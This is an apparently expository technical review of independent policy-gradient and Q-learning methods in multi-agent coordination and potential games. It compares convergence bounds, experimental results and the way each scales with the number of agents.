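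The formula above shows why the mixed equilibrium is a saddle point and why learners that start near it move away. If both agents move slightly in the same direction, the product of the two brackets becomes positive and the reward rises, while moving in opposite directions makes the product negative and lowers the reward. Learners reach the mixed equilibrium only from starts where the agents' differences cancel exactly, so random starts almost never lead there.

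### Softmax policy gradient

Most practical systems avoid the projection by using a softmax policy. Each agent keeps a number θ for every action in every global state and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(θ). Let Aᵢ(s, a), the advantage, be Qᵢ(s, a) minus the return agent i expects from its current policy in s. The update is then

new θᵢ(s, a) = θᵢ(s, a) + η × d(s) × πᵢ(a|s) × Aᵢ(s, a).

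The factor πᵢ(a|s) makes the update very small for an action with a probability of 0.001, even if that action is much better than the alternative. The gradient is zero at any deterministic policy, good or bad, so softmax learners have stopping points that are not equilibria.

They never reach these points exactly, because a softmax policy gives every action some probability. Chen and colleagues proved that if the parameters converge, the resulting policies form a Nash equilibrium. Taken literally, their assumption excludes every deterministic policy, because the parameters of such a policy would have to be infinitely far apart. Chen and Zhang later assumed only that the policies converge, which fits the coordination game better.

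Convergence is guaranteed if the stopping points are isolated from each other, but in a coordination game they may not be. If the published five-agent game has no transition noise and four agents always aim for 0, the fifth agent's choice has no effect on the reward. Every policy of the fifth agent is then a stopping point, and these points form a continuous line.

In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022) proved a bound on the number of steps convergence takes. The bound grows with 1/c², where c is the smallest probability that any agent gives to its currently best action, in any global state, at any point in the run. Nobody can know c before the run, but if that probability dips to 1% even once, the bound is 10,000 times larger than when c is close to 1.

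They demonstrated the problem on a one-shot game with a shared reward, in which one agent has three actions and the other has two. Each agent started with equal probabilities for all its actions. The gradient and c both fell close to zero while the Nash gap was still large, so an experimenter who stopped training when the gradient was small would wrongly conclude that the learners had converged. Computing the exact Nash gap would reveal the mistake.

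### Natural policy gradient

The natural policy gradient corrects for the softmax by measuring a step by how much it changes the policy, not how much it changes the parameters. For table policies, the correction cancels both d(s) and πᵢ(a|s), leaving

new θᵢ(s, a) = θᵢ(s, a) + η × Aᵢ(s, a).

Each agent multiplies the probability of every action by exp(η × advantage) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Actions with the same advantage now gain equally in θ, regardless of how often the agent chooses them or visits their states.

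The table shows the effect in the two-agent game. Agent 2 always aims for 0, and agent 1 does too except in one global state, where it usually aims for 1. The last two columns give the approximate number of updates agent 1 needs to raise its probability of aiming for 0 in that state to 50%, with η = 0.1.

| State where agent 1 is wrong | Starting probability of aiming for 0 | Softmax gradient | Natural gradient |
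|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), often visited | 10% | 6 | 18 |
| (0,0), often visited | 1% | 50 | 39 |
| (1,1), rarely visited | 10% | 71 | 11 |
| (1,1), rarely visited | 1% | 560 | 23 |

The plain gradient can be faster in the states the agents visit most, but it may barely correct poor behavior in a rare state. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments for 400 iterations, fewer than the plain gradient needs in the last row.

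A learning rate of 0.1 can give different step sizes in different papers. Other papers write the natural update with an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which makes each step 20 times longer when γ = 0.95. A comparison of the two methods' speed therefore needs the exact update as well as η.

Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* that the policies of agents using independent natural policy gradient approach an equilibrium if the steps are small enough. They showed that the agents' separate natural gradient updates together equal one natural gradient update on the shared potential, and that a small enough step can't lower the potential. They also point out that different starting policies can lead to equilibria with different values.

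The "always" in the title holds only under certain conditions. For the two-agent game, the proof covers step sizes only up to about 8 × 10⁻⁹, far smaller than anyone would use in practice. According to both later softmax papers, it also assumes that the stopping points are isolated.

The steps cannot be arbitrarily large, however. Suppose agent 1 favours 0, agent 2 favours 1, and both take very large steps. Each switches to its best reply to the other's old policy, so they swap actions, and at the next update they swap back. Fox and colleagues cite a result that the same kind of update can behave chaotically in one-shot potential games when its steps are large.

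Their theorem gives no rate, but Zhang, Mei and colleagues derived one that grows with 1/c instead of 1/c². In their one-shot game, the natural gradient was generally faster than the plain gradient, but it still got stuck from about iteration 100 to 400. Rescaling the gradient therefore reduces the problem of neglected actions without removing it. With one learner, the corresponding bound doesn't contain c. Proofs for one learner measure progress towards a single best return, and a game with several equilibria of different value has no such common target.

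### Letting one agent move at a time

Chen and colleagues couldn't prove a rate for agents that all make natural updates at once, so they analysed a variant in which only one agent changes per round:

1. Each agent makes K natural gradient updates while treating the other agents' policies as fixed.
2. The experimenter computes how much each agent's new policy would raise the return on its own.
3. The agent with the largest gain keeps its new policy, and all the others go back to their old ones.

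If K is large, each agent gets close to its best reply. Every round then either raises the return by at least half the tolerance δ or shows that the agents are already within δ of an equilibrium. The return can't rise forever, so the process ends. The total number of inner updates grows with 1/δ².

The method requires a central comparison in every round and discards much of its work. The theorem requires a K of about 10,000 to guarantee a Nash gap of at most 1% of the best return in the two-agent game. The experiments used values from 1 to 50. The best value was 50 with two agents but 5 with either three or five agents, so getting closer to a best reply doesn't always help.

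This is also the only method for which the paper bounds the quality of the outcome. The bound can't exceed the share earned at the worst equilibrium, which is at most 50% in this two-agent game.

The update rule can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. The next table shows calculated results for two agents that each use one probability after every global state. The starting parameters come from the same normal distribution as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and the agents learn until they settle. The gradient methods take very small steps, and the last method uses exact best replies.

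| Method | Starts that end with both agents at 1 |
|---|---|
| Softmax gradient | 32% |
| Natural gradient | 29% |
| Projected gradient | 26% |
| Best reply, one agent at a time | 21% |

All four algorithms have the same equilibria but can take different paths to them. Suppose agent 1 aims for 0 half the time and agent 2 does so 20% of the time. Under projected gradient play, agent 2 pulls agent 1 towards 1 faster than agent 1 pulls agent 2 towards 0, and both end at 1. Under the one-at-a-time rule, agent 2 has more to gain by switching to 0 than agent 1 has by switching to 1, so agent 2 switches first, agent 1 follows, and both end at 0.

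These differences are modest, and ten starts are too few to detect them reliably. Policies that respond to the global state could also change the order.

### The log barrier

The log barrier, the penalty on very unlikely actions, tackles the problem of vanishing probabilities directly. In Chen and colleagues' version, it adds

(λ/|S|) × (1/|Aᵢ| − πᵢ(a|s))

to the gradient for each parameter, where |S| is the number of global states, |Aᵢ| is the number of agent i's actions and λ sets the strength. An action that is less likely than average gets a push upwards, even if its own gradient has almost disappeared.

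With the barrier, a small gradient does imply a small Nash gap. Chen and colleagues proved that the gap is at most 2λM when the agents' regularised gradient is small enough. Zhang, Mei and colleagues proved a similar result and showed that the barrier removes c from the bounds for both the plain and the natural gradient. But the barrier also makes the agents settle slightly away from the true equilibrium. Both papers' theorems assume that all agents start from equal probabilities, and in the published three-agent game, agents that start there never move.

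The experiments tried λ = 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. In the two-agent game, the theorem limits the gap to 1.5% of the best return at λ = 0.01 and 15% at λ = 0.1. From λ = 1 upwards, the limit exceeds the best return, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The agents' behaviour may still be reasonable at λ = 1. In a calculation for agents that have agreed on 0, they aim for the wrong place about 15% of the time after the rare state (1,1), but less than 1% after (0,0). At λ = 100 they have hardly learned anything and aim for 0 only about 52% of the time.

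The barrier gives every state the same weight, while the reward's gradient is proportional to d(s), how often state s is visited. The barrier is therefore strongest relative to the reward in rarely visited states. Zhang, Mei and colleagues considered weighting the barrier by visits too, but each agent's update would then depend on the other agents' policies as well as its own.

They chose the barrier over an entropy bonus, the more common way of keeping policies random, because the barrier pushes harder against very small probabilities, which made their proof possible. They don't claim that it works better in practice. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they don't divide the barrier by the numbers of states and actions, so the same λ makes it eight times as strong in the two-agent game.

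Even a well-chosen barrier keeps agents trying both actions without directing them to the better place. An agent whose partner aims for 1 most of the time still has a gradient towards 1. To change that direction in the two-agent game, the barrier would have to make the partner aim for 0 at least 37.5% of the time, which would ruin the final policy unless the experimenter later weakened the barrier.

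### Results with two, three and five agents

Chen and colleagues used exact gradients to compare these softmax methods on the game. For table policies, they used ten random starts. The natural gradient was fastest at every group size, measured by both the Nash gap and the share of the optimum. The best-response variant came second and the plain gradient last. The final shares followed the same order overall.

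The simplest version of the natural gradient, in which all agents update at once, beat the variant for which the paper gives a convergence rate. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the simple version should converge too, and left the proof to future work. The convergence rate that Zhang, Mei and colleagues proved the same year applies to the simple version.

The result is weaker evidence that the natural gradient converges to better equilibria. In the calculation above, its failure rate is only three points below the plain gradient's, and the best-reply method does better than both. The natural gradient's lead in the published curves may come partly from speed.

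Even the speed comparison is hard to interpret. Under the update rules as printed, two agents choosing at random take a first step about 2.5 times as large with the plain gradient as with the natural one. Yet the natural gradient learns clearly faster, which would be easier to explain if the program included the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). A fairer test would tune the learning rate separately for each method.

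Chen and colleagues also replaced the tables with small neural networks and ran them from 20 random starts. Each agent's network receives the global state as a list of 0s with a single 1, passes it through two hidden layers and outputs a probability for each action. When both were trained with the plain gradient, the networks learned much faster than the tables and reached a higher share. Early in training, these networks were also ahead of the tables trained with the natural gradient, but those tables later overtook them and finished with the highest share of all.

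A network can represent the same policies as a table here, so the advantage must come from how it learns. One likely reason is that the global states share the network's later weights, so updates from frequent states also change behaviour in rare ones, where a table trained with the plain gradient learns slowly. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but a simple test would be to give the table one extra parameter per action, shared by all global states.

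The log barrier made much more difference with networks than with tables. It raised the final share and reduced the final Nash gap, especially with five agents. Among the network methods, the plain gradient worked best in small groups, and the barrier combined with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step length for each weight, worked best in large ones. With five agents, even that combination finished well below the natural gradient with tables.

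Chen and colleagues leave learning from samples to future work.

### Agents that see earlier choices

In the designs of Chen and Zhang, agents choose in a fixed order and may see some or all of the earlier choices. A Bayesian network, drawn as a diagram of arrows, specifies who sees whose action. The probability of a joint action is the product of each agent's probability of choosing its own action, given the global state and the actions it sees.

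They compared three fixed designs, using softmax tables, exact gradients and 50 random seeds:

| Design | What each agent sees besides the global state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing | Lower share than full dependence at every group size |
| Chain | The action of the agent just before it | Same as full dependence with two agents, similar with five, poor with three |
| Full dependence | All earlier agents' actions | Highest share, but below 100%, and slowest to converge |

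With three agents, full dependence requires learning seven probabilities per global state, compared with five for the chain and three for independent agents. The paper gives this as a possible reason that full dependence converges more slowly.

The paper doesn't explain why the chain did poorly with three agents even though a chain can represent the best policy. The published three-agent rewards may be part of the reason, because they give agents that choose at random no initial push towards 0. Repeating the experiment with the reward rule that the earlier paper describes in prose would show whether the problem lies in the chain or in the rewards.

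The proof for these designs treats the global state and the actions an agent sees as one larger state. The agent then has a row of probabilities for each combination, and the convergence proof for independent agents applies with little change. As before, it guarantees only an equilibrium, but with full dependence it guarantees the optimum, provided that every combination of global state and earlier actions keeps a positive discounted frequency.

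Under that condition, the last agent sees everything that matters, so it learns the best reply to every combination. The agent before it can then rely on those replies, and so on back to the first agent, whose choice leads to the best joint action.

Learning itself can break the condition. If agent 1 increasingly aims for 1 after some global state, agent 2 gets fewer chances to learn what to do when agent 1 aims for 0, and the gradient for that row shrinks towards zero. In the two-agent game, if agent 2 aims for 1 whenever agent 1 does, agent 1 benefits from aiming for 0 only if agent 2 would follow at least 60% of the time. Agent 2 always gains by following, so the outcome depends on whether it learns to do so before agent 1 stops trying 0. According to Chen and Zhang, this kind of failure is why full dependence stays below 100%.

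They also used a neural network to choose which agents see which others in each global state, and trained the agents from samples with a version of MAPPO. This beat independent agents in both the two-agent and five-agent games. Compared with fixed full dependence, it did better with two agents and about as well with five. They suggest that changing the connections made the agents try more combinations. By the end, the network used only 55% of the possible connections with two agents and 53% with five, up from 50% in both cases.

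Seeing another agent's action requires communication, which may be hard to provide once the agents are in use. In two scenarios from a StarCraft benchmark, Chen and Zhang began training with dense connections between agents and gradually removed all the connections. The resulting agents acted independently but outperformed agents trained independently from the start. Independent policies good enough to win therefore existed, and the temporary connections helped training find them.

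### Learning from samples on a grid

All the results on the two-place game with table policies rely on exact gradients. *Gradient play in stochastic games* also includes a method in which each agent sees only the global state, its own actions and its own rewards. The paper tests this method on its 3×3 grid game, where meeting in either of the two rewarded corners earns 1.

Each round works as follows:

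1. The agents keep their policies fixed and act for 10,000 steps.
2. From its own record, each agent estimates how often each of its actions leads to each next global state, and what reward it earns.
3. Each agent solves the resulting equations for the values of its actions and the frequency of each global state, and multiplies them to get its gradient.
4. Each agent takes a projected gradient step that leaves every action with some minimum probability.

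The agents must keep their policies fixed during a round because each agent's environment includes the other agents. When they change their policies, the old records no longer match the environment. For the same reason, the agents can't reuse data from earlier rounds, although a single learner often can.

In the experiment, the agents made random choices 10% of the time, so each of the five moves had a probability of at least 2%. Over 300 rounds, or 3 million steps, the total reward rose and the Nash gap fell close to zero. The forced random moves kept the gap from reaching zero.

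Plots of how often the agents shared a row or a column show that both were at the same edge of the grid most of the time. The plots treat rows and columns separately, so they can't distinguish a rewarded corner from an unrewarded one, but the rising reward shows that the agents did meet in the rewarded corners.

The method needed far less data than the theoretical bound, which for a grid this size is more than 10¹⁷ steps per round, whatever the discount factor. The experiment is encouraging for learning from samples, but it provides little evidence that the agents can choose the better of two agreements. Both corners give the same reward, so the agents only had to agree on one of them. A version with rewards of 2 and 1 would test whether they can also agree on the better one.

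### Independent Q-learners

Before these gradient results, most work on independent learners used Q-learning. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) compared several variants on games where the agents shared a reward and could not see each other's actions.

Plain Q-learning moves an action's estimated value towards each new result. The other variants change this in different ways:

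- Distributed Q-learning ignores results that are worse than the current estimate, on the assumption that a partner's mistake caused them. It also keeps its current action until it finds a better one, which stops agents from switching between equally good agreements.
- Hysteretic Q-learning responds to bad results, but more slowly than to good ones.
- Recursive FMQ mixes the best result and the average result for each action, giving more weight to the best if it occurs often.
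- WoLF-PHC adjusts its policy slowly when it is doing better than its own average policy and quickly when it is doing worse.

The table gives the percentage of trials that ended at the best joint action or policy. In the penalty game, two joint actions are equally good, and the agents lose 100 if each aims for a different one. In the two-stage game, the first agent chooses between a safe reward of 7 and a second stage in which the agents earn more if their actions match but lose 100 if they don't. The "random" versions replace one fixed reward with a random one that has the same average.

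| Algorithm | Penalty game | Climbing game | Climbing, random | Two-stage game | Two-stage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 97 | 16 | – | 6 | 12 |
| Distributed | 100 | 100 | 7 | 100 | 0 |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 | 39 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| WoLF-PHC | 0 | 0 | – | 8 | 14 |

Distributed Q-learning is an optimistic learner and, as expected, solves the games with fixed rewards and fails when a reward is random. Recursive FMQ performs best, but it works only in one-shot games. When every reward in the Climbing game was random, recursive FMQ succeeded in 58% of trials and hysteretic learning succeeded in none.

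Plain Q-learning's 97% success rate in the penalty game depended on careful tuning. The agents began by choosing almost at random, and the temperature, which controls the randomness, shrank by a fixed percentage each round. Shrinking it by 0.3% gave the 97% rate, while 0.2% gave 73% and 1% gave 62%. If a comparison had used a single schedule for every algorithm, the ranking could therefore have depended heavily on the schedule chosen.

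Matignon and colleagues identified five causes of failed coordination. Exact gradients and two places remove most of them from the two-agent coordination game:

| Cause | Meaning | In the two-agent game with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-selection | Several best equilibria exist, and mixing them gives a worse result | Absent, since only one agreement is best |
| Non-stationarity | The other agents keep changing, so the same action earns different amounts over time | Present |
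| Stochasticity | Random rewards or transitions hide the effect of an action | Absent, since the gradient averages over them |
| Alter-exploration | One agent's random trials disturb what the others learn | Absent, since agents don't learn from trials |
| Shadowed equilibria | An agent that leaves a good equilibrium alone can get less than the worst result of leaving another one alone | Absent, since any mismatch earns 0 |

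Gradient learners with small steps settle in that game, so non-stationarity alone can't explain the failures. The learners fail because they start on the wrong side of the line between the two agreements. Game theorists would call this an equilibrium selection problem, but Matignon and colleagues deliberately use "Pareto-selection" more narrowly, for choices among the best equilibria only. The coordination game therefore isolates a difficulty that is missing from their list.

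The published three-agent game adds a shadowed equilibrium. If all three agents choose 0 and one switches, the reward falls to 0, but if all three choose 1 and one switches, the reward is still 1. The worse agreement, on 1, therefore shadows the better one, on 0. Under the rule described in the paper's text, the better agreement shadows the worse one. A learner that handles shadowed equilibria well could thus have an advantage in one version of the game but not the other.

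## Increasing the number of agents

Published experiments on the coordination game stop at five agents, so claims about larger groups rest mostly on theory. *Gradient play in stochastic games* states in its abstract that the number of updates needed to get near an equilibrium "scales linearly, instead of exponentially, with the number of agents". This is true if the number of global states stays the same, but in the coordination game that number doubles with every added agent.

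### What the linear claim leaves out

Zhang and colleagues prove that projected gradient play brings the average squared Nash gap down to δ² within

64 × M² × |S| × Σ|Aᵢ| × (Φmax − Φmin) / ((1 − γ)³δ²)

updates. Here |S| is the number of global states, Σ|Aᵢ| is the sum of the agents' action counts, and Φmax − Φmin is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. M, as before, is the largest ratio between how often two sets of policies visit the same state. For softmax policies with a log barrier, the bound of Chen and colleagues has the leading term

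328 × N × M² × |S|² × |A|² × (Φmax − Φmin) / ((1 − γ)³δ²),

where |A| is the largest number of actions any agent has.

In the coordination game, Σ|Aᵢ| is 2N, which is the linear part of the first bound. But |S| is 2^N, and M grows too. To find M, take the share of discounted time that the agents spend in one particular global state. The random first state contributes (1 − γ)/2^N. At each later step, the chance of landing in that state is ε^N if every agent aims away from it and (1 − ε)^N if every agent aims for it. The share therefore lies between

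(1 − γ)/2^N + γε^N and (1 − γ)/2^N + γ(1 − ε)^N,

and M is the second value divided by the first. With the published noise and discount factor, M is 35.5 for two agents, 97 for three and 358 for five.

Going from two agents to five therefore multiplies M² by about 100, |S| by 8 and the linear part by 2.5. Together, these increases make Zhang and colleagues' bound about 2,000 times larger. Chen and colleagues' bound contains the square of |S|, so it becomes about 16,000 times larger.

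Other bounds grow more slowly. The bound in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* replaces M with a smaller constant D, which compares how often a state is visited with its probability of being the starting state. In the coordination game, D rises from 3.1 with two agents to 18 with five. *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Barakat and He, 2024) proves a bound for the natural policy gradient that grows with √N instead of N and doesn't depend on the number of actions. This bound also contains a visitation constant, which equals D in this game. The table shows each bound divided by its value for two agents.

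| Bound | Grows with | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, projected gradient | N × 2^N × M² | 22 | 2,000 | 47 million |
| Chen and colleagues, softmax with log barrier | N × 4^N × M² | 45 | 16,000 | 12 billion |
| Leonardos and colleagues, projected gradient | N × 2^N × D² | 10 | 660 | 15 million |
| Alatur and colleagues, natural gradient | √N × D | 2 | 9 | 240 |

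The last row is still exponential, since D grows by a factor of about 1.8 per agent. It also assumes that another constant in the bound, which depends on the starting policies, stays the same as the group grows.

These are upper limits, not predicted running times. For two agents and a Nash gap of 1% of the best return, Chen and colleagues' bound is about 2 × 10¹⁴ updates, while their experiments ran for 400. Part of the difference comes from the learning rate, which was about 50,000 times larger in the experiments than the theorem allows, once the rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because the bound is so loose, it can grow 16,000-fold while the learners slow down far less.

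Separate learning avoids the exponential growth in joint actions, but it does not reduce the number of states. If the agents ignored the global state, |S| and M would both be 1, and the first two bounds would grow linearly.

The theoretical bound is much worse when agents learn from samples. Zhang and colleagues describe their sample bound as linear in the number of agents too, but it also depends on the lowest probability of reaching any global state, which is ε^N here. Going from two agents to five multiplies the bound by about 3 × 10¹⁶, so it is not a practical guide for planning experiments.

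### A weaker push in larger groups

Group size also affects the gradient directly, and here exact calculations can replace bounds. Suppose the agents receive r₀ if they are all in 0, r₁ if they are all in 1 and nothing otherwise. One agent's move then matters only if all the others are in the same place. If the others choose at random, they are all in 0 with probability 1/2^(N−1), and all in 1 with the same probability. Landing in 0 instead of 1 therefore raises the average reward by

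(r₀ − r₁) / 2^(N−1).

With transition noise ε, aiming for 0 instead of 1 has only 1 − 2ε times the effect it would have without noise. When the rewards are 3 and 2 and ε is 0.1, the gain from aiming for 0 is 0.40 with two agents, 0.20 with three, 0.05 with five and less than 0.002 with ten.

The tipping point moves as well. If each of the others lands in 0 with probability q, the two places are equally good when r₀q^(N−1) = r₁(1 − q)^(N−1), which gives

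q* = 1 / (1 + (r₀/r₁)^(1/(N−1))).

For rewards of 3 and 2, q* is 0.40 with two agents, 0.45 with three, 0.47 with five and 0.49 with ten. In a large group, a slight majority preference for one place makes the agents far more likely to all choose it than to all choose the other, and this outweighs the difference in reward. The agents' starting preferences therefore matter more, relative to the quality of the two places, as the group grows. For agents that ignore the global state and start from Chen and colleagues' random parameters, the first push on a given agent is towards 0 in 64% of starts with two agents and 58% with five. This share approaches one half in larger groups.

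The weaker push slows learning down. If all agents start with equal probabilities and follow the natural gradient at a learning rate of 0.1, reaching a 90% probability of aiming for 0 takes about 24 updates with two agents, 32 with three, 74 with five and 1,000 with ten. The slowdown is smaller than the drop in the first gradient suggests, because each agent's shift towards 0 strengthens the push on all the others. Ten agents barely change for most of the 1,000 updates and then agree quickly. An experimenter who stopped after 400 updates would see them still playing almost at random and might conclude that they had failed.

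The increase is steeper for agents that learn from samples. In a group of two, an agent with random partners needs about 100 reward samples to detect the difference between 0 and 1 at two standard errors. It needs about 1,560 in a group of five and 53,000 in a group of ten.

Much of this comes from requiring unanimity. The next table covers three rules with rewards of 3 and 2. It gives the average gain from landing in 0 instead of 1 when the other agents choose at random.

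| Reward rule | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the same place | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.0020 | 0.000002 |
| At least four-fifths in the same place | – | – | 0.25 | 0.070 | 0.0074 |
| Average over pairs | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Averaging over pairs makes the gain exactly 1/N, so a group of 20 still gets a usable signal. Requiring four-fifths only delays the problem.

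### Why the published curves do not isolate group size

Chen and colleagues vary both the number of agents and the reward rule. Groups of two or three must be unanimous to earn the reward, while the group of five needs only four to agree. The paper plots results for all three group sizes side by side, so readers may attribute the differences to scale alone.

The looser reward rule in the five-agent game changes which state agents are first pushed towards. If an agent's partners act at random, landing in state 0 rather than state 1 gains it an average of 0.50 in the two-agent game, zero in the three-agent game and 0.13 in the five-agent game, based on the rewards in the pseudocode. By this measure, three agents have the hardest start. Under the three-agent rule, five agents would have earned 3 for unanimity in state 0, 2 for unanimity in state 1, 1 for any other majority in state 1 and 0 for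 any other majority in state 0. The gain would then have been −0.25, which would first have pushed agents towards state 1, the worse state.

Chen and Zhang's chain design did poorly with three agents but not with five, which suggests that group size was not the main difficulty.

Three other things vary with the number of agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments:

- **Network size.** Each hidden layer has 2^N units, so an agent's network has about 50 weights with two agents and about 2,200 with five. A comparison of networks across group sizes is also a comparison of small and large networks.
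- **Visits to each state.** At random play, each global state receives an eighth as many discounted visits with five agents as with two. The plain softmax gradient is proportional to these visits. Its first step is therefore about 32 times smaller in the published five-agent game, with a factor of 8 from the visits and 4 from the rewards.
- **Starting policies.** Each agent draws separate random preferences for every global state. With 32 states instead of 4, these preferences average out more, so an agent is less likely to begin with a strong overall leaning.

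The natural gradient cancels the number of visits, which alone should widen its lead over the plain gradient in larger groups. But the published curves mix any such effect of scale with the effect of the new reward rule. The experiments also don't show whether the number of agents or the rewards made a smaller K best for the best-response method in larger groups.

Comparisons between algorithms at one group size avoid the problem, because all the algorithms faced the same rewards.

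### A fairer comparison

A fair test of group size should keep the required fraction and the range of rewards fixed. For groups of two, three and five, the simplest choice is to require unanimity in every game, with rewards of 3, 2 and 0. Differences among these results then measure the effect of group size. To measure the effect of the rule, the experimenter can run the five-agent game again, requiring only four out of five agents to agree, and compare the two five-agent results.

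Even then, the push towards 0 shrinks as the group grows. This is a real consequence of needing everyone to agree, so it belongs in the result. An experimenter who wants to keep the tipping point fixed can instead average the reward over pairs, as suggested earlier.

The noise level ε must also be chosen, since noise lowers the chance that a whole group reaches its intended state. Lowering ε in larger groups keeps this chance constant, but also makes actions more reliable and unintended states rarer. It seems better to leave ε at 0.1 and report returns as a share of the optimum for each group size. Training should continue until the Nash gap falls below a fixed percentage of the best return, because a limit of 400 updates puts large groups at a disadvantage. To make the starting points comparable, each agent can draw one random preference and use it in every global state.

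Experiments with more agents need only modest computing time. Chen and colleagues report 30 seconds for 400 iterations with two agents, on one GPU and 32 processor cores. This rises to about 50 seconds with three agents and 200 with five. Running the four conditions above from 100 starting points would take about 13 hours at that speed, although larger groups may need more iterations. Five agents have only 32 global states, so the system of equations is tiny and better code could probably cut these times considerably.

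Exact calculation becomes difficult somewhere above ten agents. Ten agents have 1,024 global states, which is manageable. Twenty have about a million, so a full table of transition probabilities for one set of policies would have about a trillion entries.

Showing the agents only how many of them are in state 0 reduces the game from 2^N states to N + 1, so a game with 20 agents has 21 states. This suits the game's original story of choosing between two networks. The next number depends only on the current one, because an agent's old position has no effect on where it goes next. The agents can no longer use conventions that depend on which agent is where, but the experimenter can again compute every return exactly.

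### Larger groups that need to spread out

Leonardos and colleagues ran policy gradient with 8 and 16 agents in a game that rewards crowding but penalizes too much of it. In the main version, eight agents choose among four facilities, A to D. An agent's reward is the number of agents at its facility multiplied by a weight, which is lowest for A and highest for D. If more than four agents choose the same facility, the game moves from a "safe" state to a "distancing" state, where everyone's reward is lower by a large constant. The game returns to the safe state only when exactly two agents choose each facility.

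The learners estimated their gradients from batches of 20 episodes, each 20 steps long. All ten runs reached the same pattern, with four agents at C and four at D in the safe state, and two at each facility in the distancing state. The result also held when each agent had its own learning rate. With a learning rate ten times larger, the runs did not converge consistently.

Sixteen agents with five facilities also reached an optimal equilibrium in every run, though some runs took longer. In another variation with eight agents, the game could enter or remain in the distancing state by chance. The agents converged when these probabilities were 1% and 10%, respectively. At 5% and 20%, they also converged, but only after a long period near an equilibrium.

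This is encouraging evidence that separate learners can coordinate in groups larger than five. But the game has two global states regardless of the number of agents, so each agent's policy table has two rows whether there are 8 agents or 16. The experiment therefore avoids the exponential growth that makes the coordination game difficult to scale.

Spreading out also poses a different problem from gathering. Eight agents can spread across four places, two to each, in 2,520 equally good ways, and the hard part is deciding who goes where. Small differences between the agents' starting policies help with this, but in the coordination game, where everyone should do the same thing, they can lead agents to choose differently. Random play also succeeds more often in the congestion game. Eight agents choosing at random spread out correctly 3.8% of the time, while eight agents choosing at random between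 two places all meet in the better one only 0.4% of the time.

The congestion game has a bad equilibrium in which all eight agents crowd into D in the distancing state. An agent that leaves alone earns less and cannot restore the safe state. None of the reported runs ended in this equilibrium. Testing learners that start near it would be useful, since that is the closest counterpart to agents stuck in the worse place.

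### How slow learning can get

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound for fictitious play, a method in which each agent chooses the best reply to the average of everything its partner has done so far. Unlike an upper bound, a lower bound can show that learning must be slow. In the two-agent, shared-reward games the paper constructs, the number of rounds needed to get near an equilibrium grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions.

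Their example with six actions per agent shows how this happens:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents start in the bottom left corner with a reward of 1. From there, the rewards 2, 3, 4 and so on form a spiral, and the agents can reach each next reward by moving one at a time. The only equilibrium is the 11 near the centre, so the agents can't get stuck in a worse one.

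If each agent replied only to its partner's latest action, the pair would reach 11 in ten moves. In fictitious play, an agent switches to a new action only when it looks better against its partner's entire history. The play in each stage must outweigh all earlier play, so each stage takes several times as long as the one before. By hand calculation, the agents first receive 11 after roughly 2.5 to 4.7 million rounds, depending on how they break ties.

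The result shows that a shared reward and a single, optimal equilibrium are not enough to guarantee fast learning. It also gives a reason to be wary of learners that average over old data while their partners are still changing. However, the result concerns the number of actions, not the number of agents, and does not directly cover gradient methods. The construction also does not apply to a game with two actions per agent.

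### Leaving a bad convention by accident

Agents that follow exact gradients never leave the worse equilibrium once they have settled in it, regardless of group size. Agents that react to each other's actual positions can leave it by chance, and group size strongly affects how likely this is.

Suppose the reward averages over pairs, with 3 for meeting at 0 and 2 for meeting at 1, and each agent aims for the best reply to where the others just landed. An agent then switches to 0 when more than 40% of the others are there. If everyone has been aiming for 1, a switch can begin only when enough agents land at 0 by accident in the same step. With noise of 0.1, the required two agents out of five land there about once in 12 steps, five out of 11 about once in 360 steps, and nine out of 21 about once in 10,000 steps. The required fraction hardly changes as agents are added, but the chance of that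 many simultaneous accidents falls roughly exponentially.

The outcome changes if the agents form a ring and each pair of neighbours is rewarded for meeting, so that each agent only needs to match its neighbours. An agent with one neighbour in each place now prefers 0, because the reward there is 3 rather than 2. If two adjacent agents land in 0 by accident, each gives the other a reason to stay, and their outer neighbours join them at the next step. Without further accidents, 0 spreads around the whole ring. Two accidents are enough in a ring of any size, and a larger ring has more adjacent pairs in which they can happen.

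### Using local structure

Local interaction can also keep the policy tables small. An agent in the ring that sees only itself and its two neighbours needs eight rows in its table, whether the group has five members or 500.

Shibl and Gupta (2024), in *A Scalable Game Theoretic Approach for Coordination of Multiple Dynamic Systems*, analyse this kind of restriction for the natural policy gradient. In their model, a network connects the agents, and each agent's reward and next local state depend only on its neighbours. An agent learns from the states and actions of agents up to κ links away. They prove that the learners approach a policy whose Nash gap is at most

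rmax × γ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ),

where rmax is the largest possible reward. The reasoning is that influence needs time to travel through the network, and discounting shrinks whatever arrives late.

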